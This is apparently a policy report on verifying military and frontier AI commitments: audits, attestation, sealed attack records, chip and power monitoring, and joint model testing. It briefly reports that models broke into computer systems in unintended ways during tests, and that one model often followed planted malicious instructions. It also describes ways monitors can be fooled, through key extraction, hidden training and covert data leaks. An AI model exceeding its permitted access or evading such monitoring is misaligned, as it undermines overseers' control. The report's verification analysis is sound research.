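| Level | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Answers from several versions, some documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
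| 2, moderate | Some inner workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, over months | Hidden systems, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring over years | Collusion, tampered monitoring equipment or chips |
| 4, very high | The same, plus hardware checks, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

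In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make the fourth possible by late 2027. They very loosely estimated that an audit at the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two would cost several million dollars a year. A few cruise missiles cost about as much as a year of auditing at the top two levels, so money is unlikely to be a defence ministry's main obstacle.

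The second level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors, and many allies would accept that assumption about each other. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on even the third level when the stakes were very high. A rival would probably be that sceptical, and they suggest that checking US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety might eventually need the fourth level. But rivals are least willing to accept the unannounced visits and full access to models that this would involve.

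### Whether the audited system is the fielded one

An audit covers only the program the auditor saw, so an outsider also has to know that the armed forces use that program and that nobody has changed it since. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself, because armed forces would find a software inspection much too intrusive and could change the software afterwards anyway. Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, supports a ban on autonomous weapons and would like such confirmation to be possible.

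Auditors of companies can check whether customers are using the audited version of a model by comparing the statistical patterns of the two versions' answers, but a foreign inspector can't send questions to a missile in service. A more exact method uses a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If inspectors could take the hash of the program in a randomly chosen drone, they could compare it with the hash of the version they had audited. But they would be relying on the drone's own computer, which could be rigged to report the right hash while running a different program.

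*Attestation* is meant to solve that problem. It is technical proof that a particular piece of software is the one running on a particular machine, and it usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. As the machine starts up, the chip stores a hash of each piece of software before that software runs.
3. The inspector sends the machine a new random number, so that it can't replay an old answer.
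4. The chip uses its secret key to sign the random number and the stored hashes.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the audited version.

Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers, and it may help with the chips in data centres. It is less useful for a weapon because the owner can take it apart. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government with such a key could sign any hashes it liked. The United States and China would also have little reason to trust chips from each other's factories, since a factory might have kept a copy of the key.

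A state could also bypass the chip without tampering with it. It could wire a second computer to the firing circuit, or use an untampered chip in a warehouse to respond to the inspector's checks in place of a weapon running different software. If a weapon has two modes, attestation could confirm which program is installed but not which mode a crew will later choose.

Updates also make auditing difficult, because each new version has a new hash and needs a new audit. A second-level audit takes months, so under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, the armed forces could replace a model before auditors finish their report on it.

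### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggested a way around the identity problem. Inspectors would give up on proving what a weapon could do and check afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and had in mind a treaty that would ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own but allow remotely operated ones. It would make an exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells when people are too slow to respond. Their scheme has six steps:

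1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. These codes could be on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The state keeps the part from just before the target was selected until the order to fire. This is the main record of the attack, and it stays in the state's hands.
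3. A device at the control station stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
5. An international body inspects the boxes at intervals and collects the hashes.
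6. If there is good reason to suspect an attack, the body asks for the record. It computes the hash of what it receives and compares it with the hash it already holds.

The scheme depends on the last step, because once the hash has left the country, a state can't change the record undetected. Until then, the record's protection depends on the glass box. If inspectors came every three months, a state that had learned to open the boxes would have up to three months to replace an awkward record. Altmann's 2024 version would shorten that period by letting the international body collect hashes remotely. The body could also choose attacks at random and ask for the records months later, when they no longer mattered to the fighting.

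A hash can't show that a record was true when the state made it. For example, software could issue an order through the console and fake a convincing video of someone's hands entering it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim to make the evidence hard to forge.

The records would be most useful for judging how much control a person really had. They would show whether an officer studied a target for three minutes or approved it in 12 seconds. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Many armed forces would probably reject such a demanding standard, but a treaty with a looser one could use the same records.

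They also claim that leaked hashes would reveal no useful intelligence, "only strings of gibberish." This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show when and how often a state attacked. A state could hide this by combining each day's hashes into one, but inspectors would then lose the count of attacks, which they need to notice when one is missing.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. That is plausible for large drones, but Ukraine's forces received more than a million small drones in 2024. Many cost only a few hundred dollars, so adding a tamper-proof box to each would be a noticeable expense. Many small drones also destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before they strike, but the jamming that makes an unsupervised mode attractive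 could also block the transmission.

### How many records to open

Suppose a state has lodged hashes for 1,000 attacks and 20 of the records are false. Inspectors open 100 at random and recognise any false record they see. The chance that they miss all 20 is:

(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (881 ÷ 981) ≈ 0.12

They therefore have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false record. If they recognise only half of the false records they open because the forgeries are good, the chance falls to about 64%.

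Sampling is much worse at finding rare violations. If only two of the 1,000 records are false, auditors who open 100 have a 19% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. Auditors would fairly quickly catch a state that routinely let software choose targets, but they probably wouldn't catch one that did so once, on the first night of a war.

The calculation also assumes that every attack has a record. A state that wanted to hide 20 attacks could carry them out with weapons that had no glass box, or with the box disconnected. The other 980 attacks would have genuine records, and inspectors could open every one without finding anything wrong.

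This limits how much a clean result can reassure anyone. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the state has falsified 20 records. If inspectors open 100 records and find nothing, the observer's suspicion should fall to about 3%. If the observer instead gives falsified records and unrecorded attacks a 10% chance each, the same result should lower the total suspicion only to about 12%. Nearly all the remaining suspicion would be about unrecorded attacks, and opening more records wouldn't reduce it.

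To find those attacks, inspectors need evidence that the state doesn't control. Satellite images, wreckage, intercepted messages and witnesses can show that a strike took place, and inspectors can then ask for its record. If outsiders could independently document one attack in ten, they would have about an 88% chance of documenting at least one of the 20 hidden ones, the same as in the sampling example. But this assumes the hidden attacks are as visible as the others, and a state that cheated carefully would choose places with few witnesses, such as the open sea.

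The state could also say that a piloted aircraft or another country's drone was responsible. To make such excuses harder, Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. If the state let inspectors see its stocks, they might also compare the number of missiles a unit had used with its number of recorded attacks, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's books. Altmann would look for reactions too fast for a person, and also for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could direct.

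Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, were confident that inspections of factories and bases, together with national intelligence, would reveal any forbidden programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. Their reason, given in their 2013 paper, was that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that is difficult to hide. But they also wrote there that a permitted weapon might differ from a forbidden one only in a software setting. In that case, a state could do most of the testing openly, with an operator confirming each shot, and would have little left to test in secret.

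### What a military would still hide

Managed access, which lets the host hide secrets that are irrelevant to the inspection, is easier to arrange for a chemical plant than for an AI system. Inspectors can take samples near a reactor vessel even when a sheet hides its design. With a targeting model, the evidence inspectors need is often itself secret. A rival could learn from the model's weights which camouflage would fool it, and from its training images which satellites or spies supplied them.

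When two firms consider a merger, they often use a *clean room*, an isolated place or computer system where a few people can study confidential data without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting clean rooms for AI audits and dividing the work so that different auditors see different parts. The host needs to protect its model, and the auditor needs to hide the test questions so that the host can't prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the questions inside a secure chip, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

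Britain and Norway have worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. From 2007, they developed an *information barrier*, a device that could take secret measurements of a warhead and display only a red or green light. An AI version could run an inspector's tests on a sealed computer and report only whether the system passed. Both sides would have to trust the computer, so they might build several together and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. They would also have to limit the number of tests, because thousands of yes-or-no answers could reveal a lot about the system's weaknesses.

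The records of attacks would need similar protection. A full record shows how sharp a drone's cameras are and where it was flying. A state could take separate hashes of the operator video, the sensor images and the commands, and later disclose only the operator video and the commands. If the state hashed the record as a whole, inspectors would need the entire record to check any part.

Exemptions are more dangerous. If a treaty let the state in the sampling example withhold 50 of its 1,000 records as too secret, the 20 false ones would surely be among them, and the chance of finding one would fall from 88% to zero. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the sample first and counting every refusal as a failure, but then some honest states would fail because they refused to reveal real secrets.

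An ally could accept much weaker arrangements. It might rely on its partner's test team if its own officers had watched some of the tests, trust attestation by its partner's chips, and read records with the sensor images removed. Each of these would be nearly useless to a rival because a dishonest owner could rig the result. Even close allies restrict each other's access, though. In 2009 the Pentagon said it would keep the F-35 fighter's source code from all its partners, including Britain, which had put about $2 billion into developing the aircraft. The Pentagon planned to provide software upgrades itself.

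In principle, the United States and China could use sealed records for the Shenzhen understanding by lodging a hash of the record each time someone orders a major operation. Such orders would be so few that sampling would be unnecessary. But each record would contain war plans and show who was present, and it is hard to imagine either government handing one over within a year.

### The auditors that American AI companies agreed to hire

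Outside audits are beginning at some of the companies that make the models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that Trump called morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor the abilities and behaviour of their most capable models, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

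On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about the board is weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have a committee review compliance by the end of January.

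A foreign government should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, because most companies will want to announce it. Finding out what the auditor concluded will be harder. Under the accord, reports go to the board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish them. A company could therefore keep every commitment in the accord without disclosing its auditor's worst findings outside the board.

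Two companies have given outsiders some access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said it couldn't make some information public, including some about computing power and training. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

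The value of these audits also depends on who pays for them and who can edit the results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose what access they had and do no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would probably fail the last condition, since the two companies announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025.

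Published findings could still be useful abroad. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had done during tests. If METR reported that a model often ignored its operators' limits, Chinese planners would have good reason to worry about American military software built on it. A favourable report would reassure them much less, because the Pentagon might have retrained the model, removed some of its restrictions or connected it to tools that METR never saw. The auditors examine the company's controls, but the accord doesn't give them access to the classified networks where the armed forces use the company's models.

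## Checking claims about large AI models through chips, data centres and staff

Some national promises concern the largest AI models rather than particular weapons. A government might promise that no company on its territory will widely deploy a new top-end model until testers have checked whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Other states would find that easier to check than a promise about a drone, because developing such a model requires a great deal of conspicuous equipment.

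A company that trains a model on 10,000 AI chips for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days of computing. A team that trains a program to recognise tanks might use eight chips for a week, or 56 chip-days, about 16,000 times less. The 10,000 chips also draw about 10 megawatts and need an industrial cooling plant. Very few companies can supply such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

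Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explain how states could take advantage of this. They cover only activity that takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months. Organisations would confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for, and a verifier would check that the declarations were accurate and complete. A state that wanted to break the promise about testing would have four options:

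- It could show the testers a harmless model and deploy a different one.
- It could declare the right model and hope nobody noticed that the model had skipped or failed a test.
- It could train a secret model in a data centre that the verifier knows about.
- It could train one in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

Baker and colleagues give the verifier a separate task for each of the four ways to cheat. Two tasks confirm that states used their declared computing as they said and within the rules, and the other two confirm that states left no large amount of computing undeclared. A sensible cheat will pick the method least likely to be caught, so if inspectors would catch only 30% of cheats who hid a data centre but 95% of those who used any of the other three methods, the real chance of detection is about 30%.

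Checking for secret work in a known data centre comes down to a sum:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of declared work

A data centre could hide secret work within the verifier's margin of error, just as a large reprocessing plant could hide diverted plutonium. If the estimates are uncertain by 5%, a data centre with 10,000 chips could keep 500 of them on secret work all the time. One with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a large training run.

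### What chips can report about themselves

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each a largely separate way to do all four tasks. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. With *secure boot*, a chip runs only system software that an approved party has signed. That software could keep signed records of which code and data produced each model and each answer. *Confidential computing*, which runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, would let the verifier test the model without learning its owner's secrets. This layer could give more exact evidence than any other, because the records would cover the code and data themselves.

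Rivals would have to trust the chips, though, and they have good reasons not to. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model for AI work, would cost about $120 billion.

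Chips also produce simpler readings about their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to look for training, the process that produces a model. Its data come from 93 training jobs, including 59 that the researchers had disguised. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the chip, but a rival would still worry that the operator had tampered with them.

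One chip-based check is already coming into use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool confirms the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. The aim is to combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Three days later, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

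A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced chips. The strictest option is a "ping", which times a chip's reply to a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than about 400 kilometres away. A slow reply shows much less about the chip's location, because the operator could have delayed it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

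The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

All this helps Washington watch an American company's customers, but it gives Beijing no way to check American data centres. It also doesn't cover the chips China makes for itself, which may soon matter more. Reuters reported that Bessent, in his interview about the Shenzhen understanding, said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own chip industry.

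### Watching from outside the chip

A verifier who distrusts the chips could attach separate devices to them. A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips, servers or whole data centres, so the verifier can compare the traffic with the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the most revealing ones would sit between individual chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding equipment to fit them.

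Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the boundary of a whole data centre:

1. All traffic in or out passes through one gateway, and guards or cameras make sure there is no other route.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that could hide a signal and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a code.
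3. It computes hashes of the contents and gives the verifier only those. The operator keeps the originals.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which re-runs the work to see whether the declared model really gives those answers.

Glass splitters give each side its own copy of the light signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. If an operator misreported one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

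Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They also found a sizeable leak, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a dishonest operator could use those differences to send out hidden data. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also would not directly stop secret work whose results stayed inside the building.

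*Analog sensors* measure physical signs of activity, such as a chip's power use. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the verifier would re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then use the sensors to check that the declared work accounted for all the activity. Building computers that both Washington and Beijing trust would be much harder than making the sensors, which are simple and cheap.

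In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell what chips were doing from their power use if a state tried to disguise it. Trials in 2026 give some reason to be more optimistic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used the power use of one H200 chip to distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When Gargiulo disguised training in four ways, an improved detector still caught three of them at least 99% of the time.

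Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that is trained only on examples of permitted work and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between permitted inference and forbidden training, the detector found all 188 episodes of training, usually within seconds.

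In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched simulated power readings for this rhythm and found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked. It varied the amount of work in each step enough to hide the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took about two to four times as much computing.

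These results are promising, but they come from single chips and simulations. Larger deployments will probably bring problems, starting with false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of detectors together. A harder problem, which Kimpson acknowledges, is that the detector depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If a state slipped forbidden training into those recordings, the detector would learn to treat it as normal. And a power meter that can distinguish training from inference still can't show *which* model is running, which a verifier would need to know to check the promise about testing.

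### Staff and spies

The other three layers rely on people, and developing a large model takes hundreds of them. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Each list probably omits some of the people who built or maintained the data centres.

A *whistleblower programme* would let staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they could recognise a false one. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, because a government could block a phone line or a website. Anonymity and cash rewards might encourage staff to come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes protections for whistleblowers but notes that paying them might look like paying people to betray their countries.

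The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of doing so. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 94%. If the state confines the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. The 1% figure could be much too high if the staff are loyal or frightened, and the staff of a secret military project would probably be both smaller and more loyal than OpenAI's. AI is also taking over more of the engineering work, so future violations may need fewer people.

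In *interviews*, staff may reveal a violation without meaning to. Verifiers could ask many employees the same narrow questions separately and look for contradictions. This is less useful if staff have rehearsed their answers or are afraid. In early 2003, UN inspectors had the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, but many of the scientists refused or insisted on recording the conversation. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by contrast, includes research on lie detection among its proposals.

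*National intelligence* needs no permission from the other side, and states already spend heavily on it. International inspectors rely on it too. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But a government can seldom show its evidence to anyone else, so other states have to decide whether to believe its claims.

States would also have to rely heavily on intelligence to find hidden data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest part of these schemes. They estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, as long as nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. If a state deliberately hides its data centres, they can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000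 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Sales records also leave some chips untraced. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. A state could also rent chips abroad. According to IANS, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November because customers could otherwise get around export limits by using data centres in third countries.

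Having six layers also helps least at hidden sites, because several layers can fail together there. A tap or a power meter can't detect anything where nobody has installed it, and a small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the spies all at once. Six layers that each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a 98% chance, but layers that fail together aren't independent. Baker and colleagues would therefore also track chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. That would work best for new chips, since millions are already in use.

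### Which layers are ready

Governments could fairly quickly start using the three layers that rely on people, but the technical layers need much more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that don't yet exist in adequate form.

| Layer | Available today | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot, confidential computing, some location checks | Chips that a rival would trust, and records the owner can't fake or delete |
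| Network taps | Taps and hashing for ordinary networks | A working device for AI data centres and a reliable way to repeat a model's answers |
| Analog sensors | Power meters, trials on single chips, simulations | Trials in working data centres and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Practice in other kinds of regulation | Protection for staff whose own government ordered the violation |
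| Interviews | Practice in weapons inspections | Private access to staff and a reliable way to spot lies |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies and satellites | A dependable way to find small or well-hidden sites |

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. If governments allowed it, inspectors could start visiting data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no one removed any. This would be slower and more intrusive than a remote check, but inspectors wouldn't need to rely on location data from the chips themselves.

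They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Text needs very little capacity, so the group could still answer users' questions, but training across many such groups would be very slow. Suppose a model's chips have to exchange 200 gigabytes at every training step and the outside link carries 10 megabytes a second. Each exchange would take more than five hours, and 10,000 steps would take over six years. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. With a hundredth of the communication, the same 10,000 steps would take about 23 days.

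Baker and colleagues try harder to protect secrets, so they rely more on devices that don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart's approach could start sooner, but governments would have to let outsiders into their data centres. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is probably less severe in a data centre than in a command centre, provided the data centre doesn't also handle military work. A first agreement between rivals might reasonably begin with chip counts, cameras and protected whistleblowers, then add taps and sensors once those devices had withstood serious attempts to fool them. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research and that an agreement would require a lot of political will.

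### What a passed test leaves open

Even if all these checks worked, a verifier would learn only which model ran, what produced it and how it scored on the agreed tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the tests measure the danger. A model might do badly on a test about dangerous viruses because the questions were poor, and then help a patient user who asked better ones. The verifier would then correctly report that the state had kept its promise, even though the model was dangerous.

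Limits on computing have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations and the loosest at 10^27, a thousand times higher. Inspectors could perhaps enforce either limit, but they couldn't tell which one would keep people safe. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing, so a limit that works now may not work in a few years.

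Many military systems fall below the scale these methods cover. Baker and colleagues list restrictions on large military models among the rules their methods could help check, but they note that small models may often be enough for narrow tasks. For example, a drone's developers could use a few chips in an ordinary office to train a model that recognises vehicles, then run it on a processor the size of a coin.

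Small-scale use of a large model is almost as hard to monitor. A headquarters might need only one server with eight chips to run a copy. The server's activity would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and very few people would need to know about it. Baker and colleagues think chip security features or network taps might keep track of every copy, but those are among the layers that need the most research.

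### How much of the Shenzhen understanding these methods reach

Suppose the United States and China accepted all six layers at every large data centre, and all of them worked perfectly. If China's armed forces then used a large model to plan operations, American verifiers could learn which model it was and which data went into it. They could also test whether it tended to request human approval before acting.

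The armed forces could then copy the model to a server in a command bunker. The software connecting it to the missiles could be ordinary code running on an ordinary computer, with no AI chip to count. Even a complete record of the model's calculations would show only that it had recommended an attack at 2.14 in the morning, not whether a general had read the recommendation or whether the missiles would have launched without a general's approval.

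The two governments could make a narrower promise that these methods could check more easily, such as not to train any large model specifically to command major operations. Verifiers could look for military training data and for tests that resembled battle planning. But a general-purpose model might be able to command operations without special training, so a government could keep the promise and still let software make the decisions.

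People could reveal more than chips could, because an officer might know that software had started an attack. But perhaps only ten officers would know, and if each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is about 10%. The true chance is probably lower, since they would be reporting their own side to an enemy during a war.

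## Shared tests of AI systems

Even a verifier with full access to a data centre needs an agreed test. Someone has to write that test, and rival states would have to settle who runs it and who may see the questions beforehand.

A *test set* is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. It is a *shared* test set when more than one government uses it or relies on the results. The main arrangements ask very different things of the state that owns the system:

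| Arrangement | Who knows the questions beforehand | What the owner has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides run the same public test | Everyone | Announcing its own score |
| A neutral body runs a secret test | The neutral body | Giving that body access to the system |
| Allies test each other's systems | The ally that runs the test | Giving a friendly government access |
| A state tests a rival's openly released model | The state that runs the test | Nothing, since nobody asks it |

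A state can game a public test, so its score amounts to a self-report. A secret test is harder to game, but no neutral body seems to hold one for military AI. The closest civilian example is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation keeps part of it unpublished but calls that part "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen the questions. If a test runs on the computers of the model's owner, the owner can record the questions.

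### Allies testing together

Government institutes have had the most practice at joint testing. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

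The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, was a trial run on a model from Meta. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the next exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore's institute, which helped lead that exercise, reported that safeguards were on average slightly weaker in languages other than English.

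The third exercise, apparently the latest, came out in July 2025 and dealt with agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's list of participants does not include the United States.

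These exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests. Two institutes can get different scores from the same questions if one gives the model more time, better tools or clearer instructions. The network's American member was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that the developer had supplied. Governments that hadn't agreed on such details could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

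The exercises show that friendly governments can test commercial models together, but they haven't covered weapons or command systems, and China isn't a member of the network. Testing commercial models with friendly governments is a much easier problem than the one the Shenzhen understanding poses.

### Testing a rival's model without asking

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so a foreign government can download a model and test it in private. CAISI has done this repeatedly. It runs the models on its own servers with the settings the developer recommends, and it repeats a few of the developer's published tests to check that its set-up isn't lowering the scores. Using its own servers also lets CAISI keep its secret test questions from the developer, which it couldn't do with a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

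The first of these evaluations to attract much attention covered DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in its work. Other governments have since taken part in such tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On 30 October 2026, Japan's institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 and found that the model's ability to write attack code was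 more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

CAISI has also tried to measure political bias by asking models politically sensitive questions in several languages and comparing the answers with a list of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that a model's answers agree with. In late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 echoed misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers in the earlier evaluation, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. CAISI added questions between the two evaluations, so the scores aren't directly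 comparable.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, dismissed the DeepSeek evaluation as politics, partly because it had found no hidden malicious code. In Congress, Representative Khanna (2026) raised a different complaint in August 2026, that CAISI had no leader at a critical time.

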